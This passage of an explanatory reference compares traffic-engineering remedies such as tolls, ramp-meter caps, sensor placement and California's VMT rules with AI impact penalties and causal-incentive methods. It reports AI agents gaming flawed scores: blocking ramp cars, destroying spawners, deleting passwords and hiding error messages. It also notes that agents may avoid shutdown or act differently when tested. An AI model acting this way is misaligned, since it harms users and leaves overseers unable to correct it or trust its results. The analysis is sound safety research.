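- The optimizer can reach unusual states, such as a car that waits on a ramp indefinitely.

Displacement is less likely when the unmeasured part complements the measured part, because the load on both falls when fewer people use the measured part. It is also less likely when demand can disappear, because some of the cost disappears too, though people lose the value of the trips they no longer make.

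For two parallel roads, Verhoef's toll formula combines substitution and demand in one number, the share of drivers leaving the tolled road who move to the free one. Kido and Masuda extend the idea to networks with more roads. Their best toll weights the external cost on each road by how much traffic on that road changes when one more vehicle passes the toll booth. Their formula depends on a technical condition that they expect only small networks to meet.

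When delay on the receiving road rises more steeply with traffic, fewer drivers switch to it, but each one who does delays the others more. In Kido and Masuda's network, half the drivers who leave road 1 move to road 2, so each departure adds an average of 25 to other drivers' costs there. If delay on road 2 rose nine times as steeply at the same flow, only a tenth would move, but each departure would add an average of 45.

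The danger is greatest near the point where traffic starts to break down. Cook and colleagues note that removing a tenth of the traffic would probably not change speeds on a nearly empty road or on one far past that point. Adding a few cars might not change speeds much either, although in a jam they would still lengthen the queue.

Many roads are partly substitutes and partly complements. Verhoef and Small model a tolled road and a free road that both lead into the same congested city streets. Drivers who switch to the free road still use those streets, so the toll reduces congestion there only by keeping some drivers at home.

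The shape of a road network can sometimes rule out Braess's paradox without any traffic data. In this paradox, making some roads slower reduces everyone's travel time once drivers have adjusted. Milchtaich proves that for traffic between one origin and one destination, it can't occur in a series-parallel network, which is one that can be built by repeatedly joining roads end to end or side by side. Displacement can still occur in such a network. Both small networks in the toll example are series-parallel, but the toll shifts delay to the other road in only one of them.

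### How well the features fit the cases

The list of features comes partly from the cases in the table, so the table shows how well the features fit those cases but is not an independent test.

| Case | Features for displacement | Features against | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp meters | Score leaves out the ramps | Ramp and freeway are complements | Ramps improve too | Ramp waits offset about 88% of the time saved on freeways |
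| Navigation apps | Side streets are substitutes; score covers only the user | Few | Side streets get busier | Busier in California simulations, but traffic moved to big roads in Italian ones |
| London's low-traffic neighborhoods | Busy boundary roads are substitutes | People can walk or combine trips | Boundary roads get somewhat busier | No clear average change; large rises and falls on individual roads |
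| New York toll, roads into the zone | Few | Complements; people can take the subway | Traffic speeds up | Traffic sped up |
| New York toll, highways around the zone | Crowded, free substitutes | Some trips can disappear | Traffic slows down | No lasting slowdown found; effect on trucks unclear |
| Simulated merging cars | Score counts speed instead of time; agent can stop cars indefinitely | None | Ramp delay rises | Larger networks blocked the ramp, smaller ones didn't |
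| Video game with a penalty for shooting | Proxy leaves out points | Surviving longer earns points | No displacement | Larger networks did no harm |
| Target for merged pull requests | Reviewers have limited time, which the target ignores | Automated review can replace some of their work | More work for reviewers; worse code | Less human review per change; no rise in the share of reverts |
| SafeLife penalty with spawners | Penalty counts new cells; agent can destroy their source | None | Agent destroys spawners | Disruption of yellow patterns rose about tenfold |
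| Coding agents tidying a folder | Score leaves out the passwords | Deleting them brings no gain | No displacement | Three of four products deleted them anyway |

The score in every row leaves something out, so incompleteness alone can't separate the harmful cases from the harmless ones. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem likewise requires conditions beyond an incomplete proxy to guarantee harm.

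Ramp meters are the clearest case in which knowing that people use two parts of a system together fails to predict displacement. Drivers use both the ramp and the freeway to make a trip, but they can wait on either one, so a meter can move delay from the freeway to the ramp. Predicting displacement therefore also requires asking whether the optimizer can shift a burden from one part to the other while people use both.

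In London and around New York's toll zone, researchers found less displacement than the features predicted. Demand for driving may be more flexible than people assume, or the extra traffic may be on roads that researchers measured poorly. The evidence for flexible demand is stronger in New York, where Cook and colleagues found that traffic also sped up outside the zone, on average.

The results in the last column also depend on the comparison researchers chose. According to *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities*, ignoring spillovers can reverse the apparent direction of a policy's economic effect. In *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time*, a study of New York ambulances, a fire department order to take patients to the nearest hospital would have distorted a standard comparison of areas inside and outside the pricing zone.

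Structural information is available before anyone acts. In an earlier abstract, Cook and colleagues propose using travel patterns and road networks to judge how a similar toll might affect other cities. Their co-occurrence measure helps identify complements, but planners would need a separate measure of which roads drivers could use instead.

### Tasks that compete for effort

Economists have a more general way to tell substitutes from complements. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) model when a bonus for test scores would draw a teacher away from other work. Suppose the teacher puts effort t₁ into teaching the skills on a standardized test and t₂ into encouraging curiosity, at a personal cost of C(t₁, t₂). The school can measure only the tested skills and pays a bonus of α for each unit of t₁.

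The teacher adds effort to each task until a little more would cost as much as it earns. With subscripts for derivatives, this means that C₁ = α and C₂ = 0. The teacher puts some effort into curiosity without a bonus because teaching is enjoyable up to a point. When a higher bonus raises t₁, t₂ has to change too, so that C₂ stays at zero:

dt₂/dt₁ = −C₁₂ / C₂₂

Because C₂₂ is positive, the bonus's effect on curiosity depends on the sign of C₁₂, which is how much extra effort on tested skills raises the cost of a little more effort on curiosity. If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks are substitutes and the bonus draws effort away from curiosity. If it is negative, they are complements and the bonus increases effort on both. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) uses the same definitions and places Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work in this economic tradition.

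For a numerical example, let

C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + k·t₁·t₂ − m·(t₁ + t₂)

where k is C₁₂ and m represents the teacher's enjoyment of the work. The bonus is 3 per unit.

| | Substitutes (k = ½, m = 6) | Complements (k = −½, m = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Effort on tested skills, before and after the bonus | 4, 8 | 4, 8 |
| Effort on curiosity, before and after the bonus | 4, 2 | 4, 6 |
| Best bonus, if a unit of effort is worth 1 on tested skills and 3 on curiosity | −0.5 | 2.5 |

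A school that looks only at test results sees the same improvement either way, just as an agency that counted traffic on only one road could not tell how its two roads were connected.

The best bonus in the table comes from a simplified version of Holmström and Milgrom's formula:

α = B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are what one more unit of effort on each task is worth to the school. (The full formula gives a weaker bonus if the measurement is noisy and the teacher dislikes risk.) The simpler formula used here has the same form as Verhoef's second-best toll, with B₁ and B₂ as the two roads' external costs and C₁₂/C₂₂ as the share of drivers who divert. The formulas match because, as Beckmann showed, drivers' separate choices together minimize a single sum, which corresponds to C when demand is included. In Kido and Masuda's network, C₁₂ is 10 and C₂₂ is 20, so half the drivers divert.

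The formula can give a negative bonus even when the measured task is worthwhile. Holmström and Milgrom note that the best policy may then be no bonus, even if the measurement is perfect, because a worker can usually lower a measured result easily.

Holmström and Milgrom reach the same conclusion for a home remodeling contractor who finds time on any part of the job equally tiring. The client can measure whether the work finishes on schedule but not courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without them. Any bonus for finishing on time would lead the contractor to put all their effort into meeting the schedule, so a fixed payment is best. They use this to explain why such bonuses are rare in home remodeling but common in commercial construction, where buyers can check quality more easily. They acknowledge another plausible explanation, that homeowners often change the design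 partway through, which would void a deadline.

Employers can also change how much tasks compete for a worker's effort. Holmström and Milgrom find that it is best to group the tasks that are easiest to measure into one job and the rest into another. Employers can then give the first worker strong incentives without drawing effort away from the tasks that are harder to measure.

A fixed wage works because people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. But if a reinforcement learning agent earned the same reward for every action, training wouldn't steer it toward useful work. Developers can therefore weaken a flawed reward, but they can't replace it with a constant one.

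Wang and Huang turn the multitask model into an index of how strongly an AI agent's incentives are distorted for each aspect of quality:

D = λ · r/w + (1 − λ)

Here w is how much the aspect matters to people, r is its weight in the score (zero if it is unmeasured), and λ is how far the agent acts on the score instead of the true objective. If λ is 0.5 and the score gives answer length twice its proper weight, D is 1.5 for length and 0.5 for any unmeasured aspect. The agent therefore puts too much effort into length, if effort is equally productive on every aspect.

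Wang and Huang point out that developers can often calculate r before they release a model, because the reward is a program. But developers would still have to estimate w and λ. The index also assumes a fixed total effort, so more effort on one aspect of quality leaves less for the others.

### Paths from a decision to a score

Causal influence diagrams are another way to look for problems before training an agent. Such a diagram shows the agent's decision, its score (called utility) and other variables, with arrows from causes to effects. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use these diagrams to determine when an agent might benefit from influencing a variable X, which they call an instrumental control incentive. They prove that a diagram allows this incentive if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the utility. When there is such a path,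 whether the incentive exists depends on the specific probabilities and utilities.

For the two roads, the diagram looks like this:

```
toll → drivers' choices → delay on road 1 → score
              ↓
       delay on road 2
```

The agency has an incentive to influence drivers' choices and delay on road 1, since both lie on a path from the toll to the score. No such path runs through delay on road 2, so the agency gains nothing from that delay itself. It gains when drivers leave road 1, wherever they go. Everitt and colleagues state that their concept of an incentive excludes side effects of this kind.

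The diagram is also the same whether the roads are side by side, where the toll raises delay on road 2, or end to end, where the toll lowers it. The diagram therefore can't show which network will have displacement, but the sign of C₁₂ can.

These diagrams can't contain loops, so this one combines all the drivers' mutual adjustments into one variable. Suppose the diagram covers two days, and delay on road 2 today affects drivers' choices tomorrow. A path now runs from the toll through delay on road 2 to tomorrow's score, so the agency may have an incentive to influence that delay, but the diagram doesn't show in which direction. With no toll, a cheap improvement that halved the delay each unit of traffic causes on road 2 would reduce the flow on road 1 from 5 to 3.75 if the roads were side by side, but raise it from 5 to 6 if they were end to end. An agency judged only on road 1 would therefore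 gain by speeding up road 2 in the first network and by slowing it down in the second.

The method is more useful when the agent uses the harm as a means. In the merging task, a path runs from the agent's decision through the stopped ramp cars to highway speed and the score. In Lang and colleagues' installation example, a path runs through the contents of the log to the evaluator's rating. To find such paths, a designer needs to know the causal relationships but not any numbers.

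Everitt and colleagues use a similar example in which a program recommends posts and earns a reward for clicks. It can raise the reward by changing a user's opinions so that the user clicks more predictably. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model trained on the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions then no longer raises the reward, but choosing posts that interest the user still does.

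The same analysis applies to how far ahead an agent plans. *MONA* (2025) proves that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has an incentive to control every later state that affects its reward. Under the paper's alternative, the agent optimizes each step separately, using approval that takes the future into account, so it has no incentive to control later states.

### Removing the benefit of a harmful path

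*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalizes the idea behind the recommendation example. It calls a variable "delicate" if designers find it hard to specify what they want for it and an agent could easily do harm by manipulating it. The method calculates the agent's reward as if the delicate variable had followed its natural course, for example under a trusted default policy. The agent then gets no credit for results it achieves by changing that variable.

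In their illustration, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1 and the short route gives 10, but a person beside a river is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent calculates its reward as if the person were still in the way, so it takes the long route. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short route.

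An impact penalty would discourage the agent from moving the person, whatever the reason. A path-specific objective removes only the benefit of moving them, so the agent may still do it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate variable to be stable, meaning that unintended effects on it are unlikely to be bad.

They found that this condition can fail in a simulated recommendation service. Their method slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy. Some drift remained because users became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

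Traffic on road 2 fails the condition too. If the agency's score assumed that road 2 carried its usual traffic, a toll would still appear to reduce delay on road 1, and drivers would still move when the agency imposed it.

To use the method, designers also have to work out what would have happened to the delicate variable. Farquhar and colleagues explain that for effects over more than one step, designers can't learn this from experiments alone, so they need a simulator or further assumptions.

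### What both accounts leave out

Neither account predicts a side effect that brings the agent no gain. In the multitask model, an unmeasured task suffers because effort is more profitable elsewhere, and Holmström and Milgrom assume that a worker who is indifferent between two choices will follow the employer's wishes. The coding agents that deleted passwords gained nothing by it, but their score didn't reward keeping the passwords either. To predict such harms, one has to examine what an agent can alter as well as what it gains by altering it.

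Other people's responses are also easy to miss. A designer can include a response in a causal influence diagram, as with the drivers' choices above, only after thinking of it. A diagram of a navigation app might include drivers who switch routes but omit a town like Leonia that closes its streets. Everitt and colleagues add that causal relationships that change over time are hard to express in such diagrams. The multitask model is based on one worker's costs, so it can explain why a programmer writes more code but doesn't include the colleague who has to review it.

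### Where nothing is conserved

On roads, vehicles are roughly conserved. If 100 fewer cars pass a counter, those cars must be on another road, traveling at another time or parked. Researchers can therefore look for them, as Cambridge Systematics did when Minnesota switched off its ramp meters. Conservation also limits how many vehicles can turn up elsewhere as a direct result.

The rule is only approximate, because people add and drop trips. Cook and colleagues cite Duranton and Turner (2011), who found that new road capacity hardly raises speeds because driving grows in proportion. Total delay can also change when cars switch roads, since a car can cause much more delay on one road than on another.

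Some quantities in AI systems behave like traffic. A developer who spends an hour reviewing one change cannot spend it on another, so we can ask who does the extra reviewing when agents write more code. Substitutes, fixed demand and limited capacity mean much the same here as on a road. Wang and Huang similarly assume a fixed amount of effort, but a developer can give an agent more computing time, which may let it improve the measured and unmeasured parts of its work at the same time.

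Other harms don't move a fixed quantity from one part of the system to another. When an agent hides an error message, the user loses information and nobody else receives it. A deleted password doesn't reappear in another folder, and an insecure line of code can cause a loss far larger than the time it saved. Adding up a total won't reveal these harms, and the measured gain doesn't limit how large they can be.

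For such harms, the more useful warning signs are a score that leaves out the affected person and an agent that can reach states its designers never tested. A complement can still protect an unmeasured quality, as survival protected points in the video game, but someone has to check that the two improve together as the optimizer gets stronger.

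## Impact penalties compared with traffic engineers' remedies

Kido and Masuda's two-road model is simple enough to calculate exactly how an impact penalty would affect traffic. Each road delays a driver by 10 times its flow, and without a toll each carries 5 units. The agency can charge only on road 1. When the roads are parallel routes, an agency that simply minimizes total delay on road 1 charges 75, which empties the road and cuts welfare from 500 to 281.25.

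Now suppose the agency's score also includes a penalty of b times the squared change in road 2's flow. It then minimizes

10 · y₁² + b · (y₂ − 5)²

where y₁ and y₂ are the flows on roads 1 and 2. Half the drivers who leave road 1 move to road 2, so y₂ − 5 = (5 − y₁)/2, and the sum is lowest when y₁ = 5b/(40 + b). (This formula and the other results for the two roads in this section are this reference's own arithmetic.)

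| Weight b | Toll | Flow on road 1 | Flow on road 2 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 0 | 7.5 | 281.25 |
| 20 | 50 | 1.67 | 6.67 | 430.6 |
| 70 | 27.3 | 3.18 | 5.91 | 500 |
| 180 | 13.6 | 4.09 | 5.45 | 511.4 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 4.81 | 5.10 | 504.3 |

When the penalty's weight is below 70, people are worse off than if the agency had done nothing. At 180, the agency charges the second-best toll. As the weight grows further, the toll shrinks toward zero and welfare returns to 500, so too heavy a penalty loses the toll's benefit but leaves people no worse off than they would be without a toll.

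The agency would have trouble finding a weight of 180 by experiment. As it lowers the weight, delay on road 1 keeps falling, and that measurement doesn't show when welfare starts to fall too. The agency could calculate 180 from the demand and delay curves, but it could use the same curves to calculate the best toll directly.

Squaring the change also makes the penalty's weight easier to set, because small changes are barely penalized. The penalties in the gridworld experiments grew in proportion to the change instead. With a proportional penalty of weight c per unit of change in road 2's flow, the agency does nothing once c reaches 200 and does harm when c is below about 127. Lowering c from 200 by little more than a third is therefore enough to make the agency do harm, a mild version of the danger Armstrong and Levinstein saw in lowering a weight by trial and error.

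### Penalizing change on road 1 alone

An agency with no counter on road 2 could penalize changes in road 1's flow. If the penalty has weight b, road 1's flow settles at 5b/(10 + b), whether the roads are parallel or in series. The best weight is 45 for parallel roads but only 15 for roads in series, where a much higher toll is justified. If the agency uses a weight of 15 on parallel roads, it charges a toll of 30 and welfare falls to 495.

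The opposite mistake, using a weight of 45 on roads in series, does less harm, since it still achieves 70% of the possible gain. With these demand and delay curves, any weight above 17.5 leaves people in both networks better off than no toll would, so an agency without a map could do some good by choosing a heavy penalty. It would not need to know where diverted drivers go, because the penalty limits how many leave road 1.

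Penalizing change on road 2 works less well when the roads are in series. Traffic on road 2 then falls along with traffic on road 1, and the penalty counts this relief as a side effect. With the weight of 180 that was ideal for parallel roads, the agency achieves only a quarter of the possible gain. A penalty that applies only to increases on road 2 avoids this problem but gives a worse result. Traffic on road 2 never increases in this network, so the penalty never applies, and the agency charges 150 and ends all travel.

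### Pricing in the diversion

The second-best toll accounts for diversion by subtracting half of road 2's external cost from road 1's. The agency has to estimate the share of drivers who divert, but in this example, where the share is half, a rough estimate is good enough. If the agency assumed a quarter or three-quarters, it would still get at least two-thirds of the gain from the best toll. It could also count cars on road 2 after setting the toll and correct the estimate.

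The closest AI counterpart is to subtract a known side effect from the agent's score, weighted by an estimate of its harm. A company with a target for merged pull requests could deduct from the count based on the time colleagues spend reviewing each one. Unlike an impact penalty, this deduction would be larger for a small change that takes all afternoon to review than for a large change that is easy to review. But developers could lower the recorded time by approving code without reading it, which would shift the burden to whoever finds the bugs.

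### Capping the displaced cost

The agency could cap delay on road 2 instead of pricing it. Suppose it may reduce delay on road 1 as far as it likes, provided that no driver on road 2 loses time worth more than 55. The flow on road 2 can then rise to 5.5, which leaves 4 units on road 1. The toll is 15 and welfare is 511.25, almost the same as with the second-best toll. With a cap of 60, the toll is 30 and welfare falls to 495. Welfare is higher than without a toll for any cap between 50, the delay without a toll, and about 59.

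A fixed cap can work badly when demand changes. If the first trip is worth 165 instead of 150, each road carries 5.5 units without a toll and delay on road 2 is already 55, so the agency can't charge a toll. If the first trip is worth 135, the same cap lets the agency divert so many drivers that welfare drops from 405 to 395. A penalty with an inaction baseline adapts better because it is based on the difference between road 2's flow and what that flow would have been without a toll at the new level of demand. A weight of 180 still gives the best toll in both cases. But the agency has to estimate the baseline, whereas it can check compliance with a cap by timing a few trips.

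Limits on ramp queues involve a similar trade-off. Cambridge Systematics found that most cities adjust their meters to limit the queues, which makes the freeway and the whole system somewhat less efficient. In Houston and Arlington, Texas, where ramps have little room for waiting cars, the priority is to keep queues off local streets. Minnesota's four-minute cap probably also becomes more restrictive as traffic grows, since the meters have to release cars faster to stay within it.

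For AI agents, the nearest equivalents are rules that block particular actions or limit permissions. For example, forbidding an agent to delete files outside a temporary folder amounts to a cap of zero on one kind of damage. Such a rule is easy to test and doesn't depend on a penalty weight, but somebody has to anticipate the damage in order to write the rule.

### Widening the measure

An agency could also score itself on more of the system, such as total delay on both roads, but minimizing that total does not solve the problem. If the roads are side by side, total delay is lowest when road 1 carries 3 units and road 2 carries 6, which again requires the toll of 30. If the roads are end to end, total delay is lowest when nobody travels.

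| What the agency does | Welfare, side by side | Welfare, end to end |
|---|---|---|
| Charges no toll | 500 | 125 |
| Minimizes delay on road 1 | 281.25 | 0 |
| Same, with a penalty of 180 on changes to road 2 | 511.4 | 149.6 |
| Same, with a penalty of 45 on changes to road 1 | 511.4 | 195.2 |
| Same, with a penalty of 15 on changes to road 1 | 495 | 225 |
| Same, with a cap of 55 on road 2's delay | 511.25 | 0 |
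| Minimizes delay on both roads | 495 | 0 |
| Charges the best toll on road 1 | 511.4 | 225 |

The wider score covers every road but omits the value of the trips people give up. The cap also omits this value when the roads are in series, because delay on road 2 never reaches the cap. A penalty on changes discourages the agency from emptying the roads, but it doesn't measure the value of trips either.

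California changed how public agencies statewide measure a project's effects on traffic. Under the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA), agencies have to study the environmental effects of projects they propose or approve. They used to judge effects on traffic by level of service, a grade from A for free-flowing traffic to F for heavily delayed traffic (County of San Diego, *What is Senate Bill 743?*). If a new development would cause congestion, the usual remedy was to add lanes or enlarge intersections. According to CEQA Developments' *AB 130's Statewide VMT Mitigation Program* (2026), an article by a law firm, those improvements frequently led people to drive more.

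The measure also depended on where a project was. Suppose one apartment building adds 1,000 three-mile trips a day through a crowded downtown, and another at the edge of the city adds 1,000 twenty-mile trips on open roads. The downtown building adds 3,000 miles of driving a day and the other adds 20,000, but only the downtown building lowers an intersection's grade. Streetsblog San Francisco's *Attempt to Undermine VMT Rules Becomes a Bill to Study Their Use* (2024) argues that the measure made it much easier and cheaper to build sprawling suburbs than housing near jobs. The outlet favors less driving, but the incentive it describes follows from how the measure works.

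A 2013 law, Senate Bill (SB) 743, led California to replace level of service with vehicle miles traveled (VMT), the amount of driving a project adds. Under the law's text, as reproduced by FindLaw, automobile delay generally "shall not be considered a significant impact on the environment". Agencies had to use VMT from July 1, 2020, according to the California Governor's Office of Land Use and Climate Innovation's *SB 743 Frequently Asked Questions*.

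In practice, most local governments now consider both measures. *The Role of Level of Service in Post-SB 743 California* (2024), a summary from Caltrans, the state's transportation department, describes a survey in which 83% of responding local governments still required level of service analysis outside the environmental review. Only 15% had reduced those requirements. About two-thirds said that developers' combined costs for both measures were higher than before the law, though most of these called the increase slight.

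There is some evidence that the new measure has influenced where people build. Hosseinzade (2025), in *Environmental Policies from Ambition to Action*, found that housing permits in San Jose shifted toward areas where people drive less. A before-and-after comparison in one city can't rule out other causes, and it doesn't show that residents of the new housing drove less than expected. Local governments still judge projects mostly by forecasts. *SB 743 Implementation by Local Governments for Land Use Projects* found that most of them paid little attention to monitoring how much driving finished projects caused.

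On June 30, 2026, the state published guidance for a program that lets developers offset the driving their projects cause by paying into a fund for affordable housing, mainly in places where people can drive less. According to CEQA Developments, the local agency has to opt in first. The housing must also reduce driving in a way that would not have happened without the money. If the housing would have been built anyway, the payment offsets nothing, which is a baseline problem like those in AI. The state's housing department has to monitor the funded projects, and that monitoring could supply some of the missing evidence.

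Another new law, AB 2059, makes the measure less demanding in rural areas. The bill was enacted on September 27, 2026 (CalMatters, *AB 2059*, 2026). It presumes that a transportation project has no significant effect on VMT if at least 70% of it lies in nonmetropolitan counties and the agency gives notice of its environmental study by the end of 2031. Noonan (*Op/Ed*, 2026) had argued that an earlier version of the bill would allow new roads and highways that the VMT rules would have stopped. In November, voters rejected a separate proposal to change the state's environmental reviews (CBS News, *Prop. 45, measure to change California's environmental review, rejected by voters*).

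Developers of coding agents can also make their scores measure more, by asking maintainers to judge patches or by testing whether an agent can build on its own earlier work. As in California, the broader score helps only if someone collects the extra data. An impact penalty is meant to give much of the same protection without anyone having to decide which data to collect.

### Placing sensors where costs are likely to land

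Cities can't afford to count cars on every street, but they can calculate some of the missing counts from the ones they have. This works because of flow conservation: the number of cars entering a junction equals the number leaving it, except for cars that park or start a trip there. If 900 cars an hour arrive from the west and 300 from the south, and 700 leave to the north, then 500 must leave by the only other exit.

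The choice of roads matters as much as the number of counters. Suppose a road splits into two branches that later rejoin. The split and the merge each provide one equation, so two well-placed counters are enough to work out the flow on all four stretches. But if the city puts one counter before the split and the other after the merge, both count the same 1,000 cars, which doesn't show how many took each branch. If the city moves either counter to a branch and finds 600 cars there, the other branch must have 400.

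The same method works for the parallel toll roads. After a toll of 30, a counter upstream of the split would record total flow falling from 10 to 9, and road 1's counter would record a fall from 5 to 3. Road 2's flow must therefore have risen from 5 to 6, even though nobody counted cars there.

Choosing the best sensor locations in a large network is much harder. Burudgunte and Silva (2024), in *Sensor Placement for Learning in Flow Networks*, prove that placing a fixed number of sensors optimally is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast for every large network. They propose a faster approximate method and use machine learning to fill in the missing flows. In their tests on real-world data, their method gave more accurate estimates than existing ones. Even imperfect prior estimates of the flows helped a great deal, especially with few sensors.

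Engineers need fewer counters if they also know what share of cars turns each way at each junction. *Characteristics of Optimal Solutions to the Sensor Location Problem* (2011) studies how few junctions they can monitor and still work out all the flows this way. But using old turning shares to detect displacement is risky, because the toll or app that the city wants to evaluate may have changed them. Suppose 600 cars an hour reach a junction and a third of them used to turn onto a side street. If a navigation app raises that share to a half, the side street gets 300 cars an hour, but a calculation with the old share still gives 200.

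Errors are also proportionally larger on small streets. If 10,000 cars a day approach a junction and 9,500 stay on the main road, 500 must have taken the side street. But if the counter on the approach reads 2% too high, the estimate for the side street is 700, or 40% too high. A city that expects diversion onto a particular street is better off counting cars there directly, much as New York added air monitors beside highways where people feared more traffic.

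Someone also has to act on what sensors record. Cambridge Systematics reports that Phoenix once used detectors to measure the length of ramp queues, but had more success preventing long queues by adjusting the balance between street and freeway traffic every few weeks or months.

Software developers can record every file an agent changes, whereas traffic engineers can't monitor every street. Comparing a folder before and after a task would show that the passwords were gone, even if nobody had thought to look for them. But a complete list of changes doesn't show which ones matter, and for most harms in software, developers have no equation like flow conservation that would let them infer a missing entry from the others. If an agent keeps an error message out of the log, the rest of the log may still look consistent.

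### Switching the controller off

An inaction baseline only predicts what would happen without an intervention, but Minnesota measured this directly by switching off its ramp meters. Suspending the toll on road 1 would similarly show whether the two roads were side by side or end to end. The agency would need a temporary counter on road 2, much as Minnesota needed observers at the ramps.

AI researchers can do this more cleanly in a simulator, where they can run the same world with and without the agent, as Wainwright and Eckersley did in SafeLife. Goel and colleagues did something similar when they removed blocks of finished code. Developers can also give an agent a copy of a live system to work on, then compare the copy with the original.

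Outside a simulator, shutting down an optimizer reveals only the effects that stop when it stops. Ramp queues disappear when the meters are turned off, but a shutdown doesn't restore deleted passwords. People also need time to adjust, and drivers in Minnesota were still changing their habits when the experiment ended. Google's test of cooperative routing alternated between two kinds of advice from day to day, so it was better suited to measuring immediate effects on traffic than slow changes in where or when people drive.

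Finally, a ramp meter doesn't behave differently because it may be switched off. An AI agent rewarded for as long as it runs has a reason to avoid a shutdown, and one that can tell when it is being tested might behave differently during the test. Developers therefore can't assume that a trial shutdown of a capable agent will be as informative as Minnesota's shutdown of its ramp meters.

### When nobody knows where the cost will go

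Prices, caps and extra counters all require someone to name the road, person or file at risk, but an impact penalty doesn't. A penalty on lost options can discourage an agent from deleting the only copy of some passwords even if nobody listed that file, as long as the agent represents the file and the penalty gives it enough weight. This is most valuable in unfamiliar settings, where designers know little about how things are connected.

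When designers know how the parts of a system are connected, a general impact penalty discards useful information. If two toll roads run end to end, a map is enough to show that less traffic on road 1 also means less on road 2, but a penalty on changes to road 2's traffic discourages that improvement. Traffic engineers can use the map to decide whether diversion is possible, estimate how much to expect, and put a traffic counter where they expect it.

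Traffic engineers' remedies are also easier for outsiders to check. Anyone with a stopwatch can check whether a driver waited more than four minutes at a ramp. To check an impact penalty, an outsider would need to know what the agent compared the world with, which changes it could represent and whether it correctly forecast what would happen if it did nothing. A designer can make part of the checking easier by setting explicit limits on known harms and keeping the penalty for the rest. On the toll roads in series, for example, a cap on road 2's delay alone does not stop the agency from emptying both roads, but adding a penalty of 45 on changes to road 1 raises welfare from zero to 195.2.
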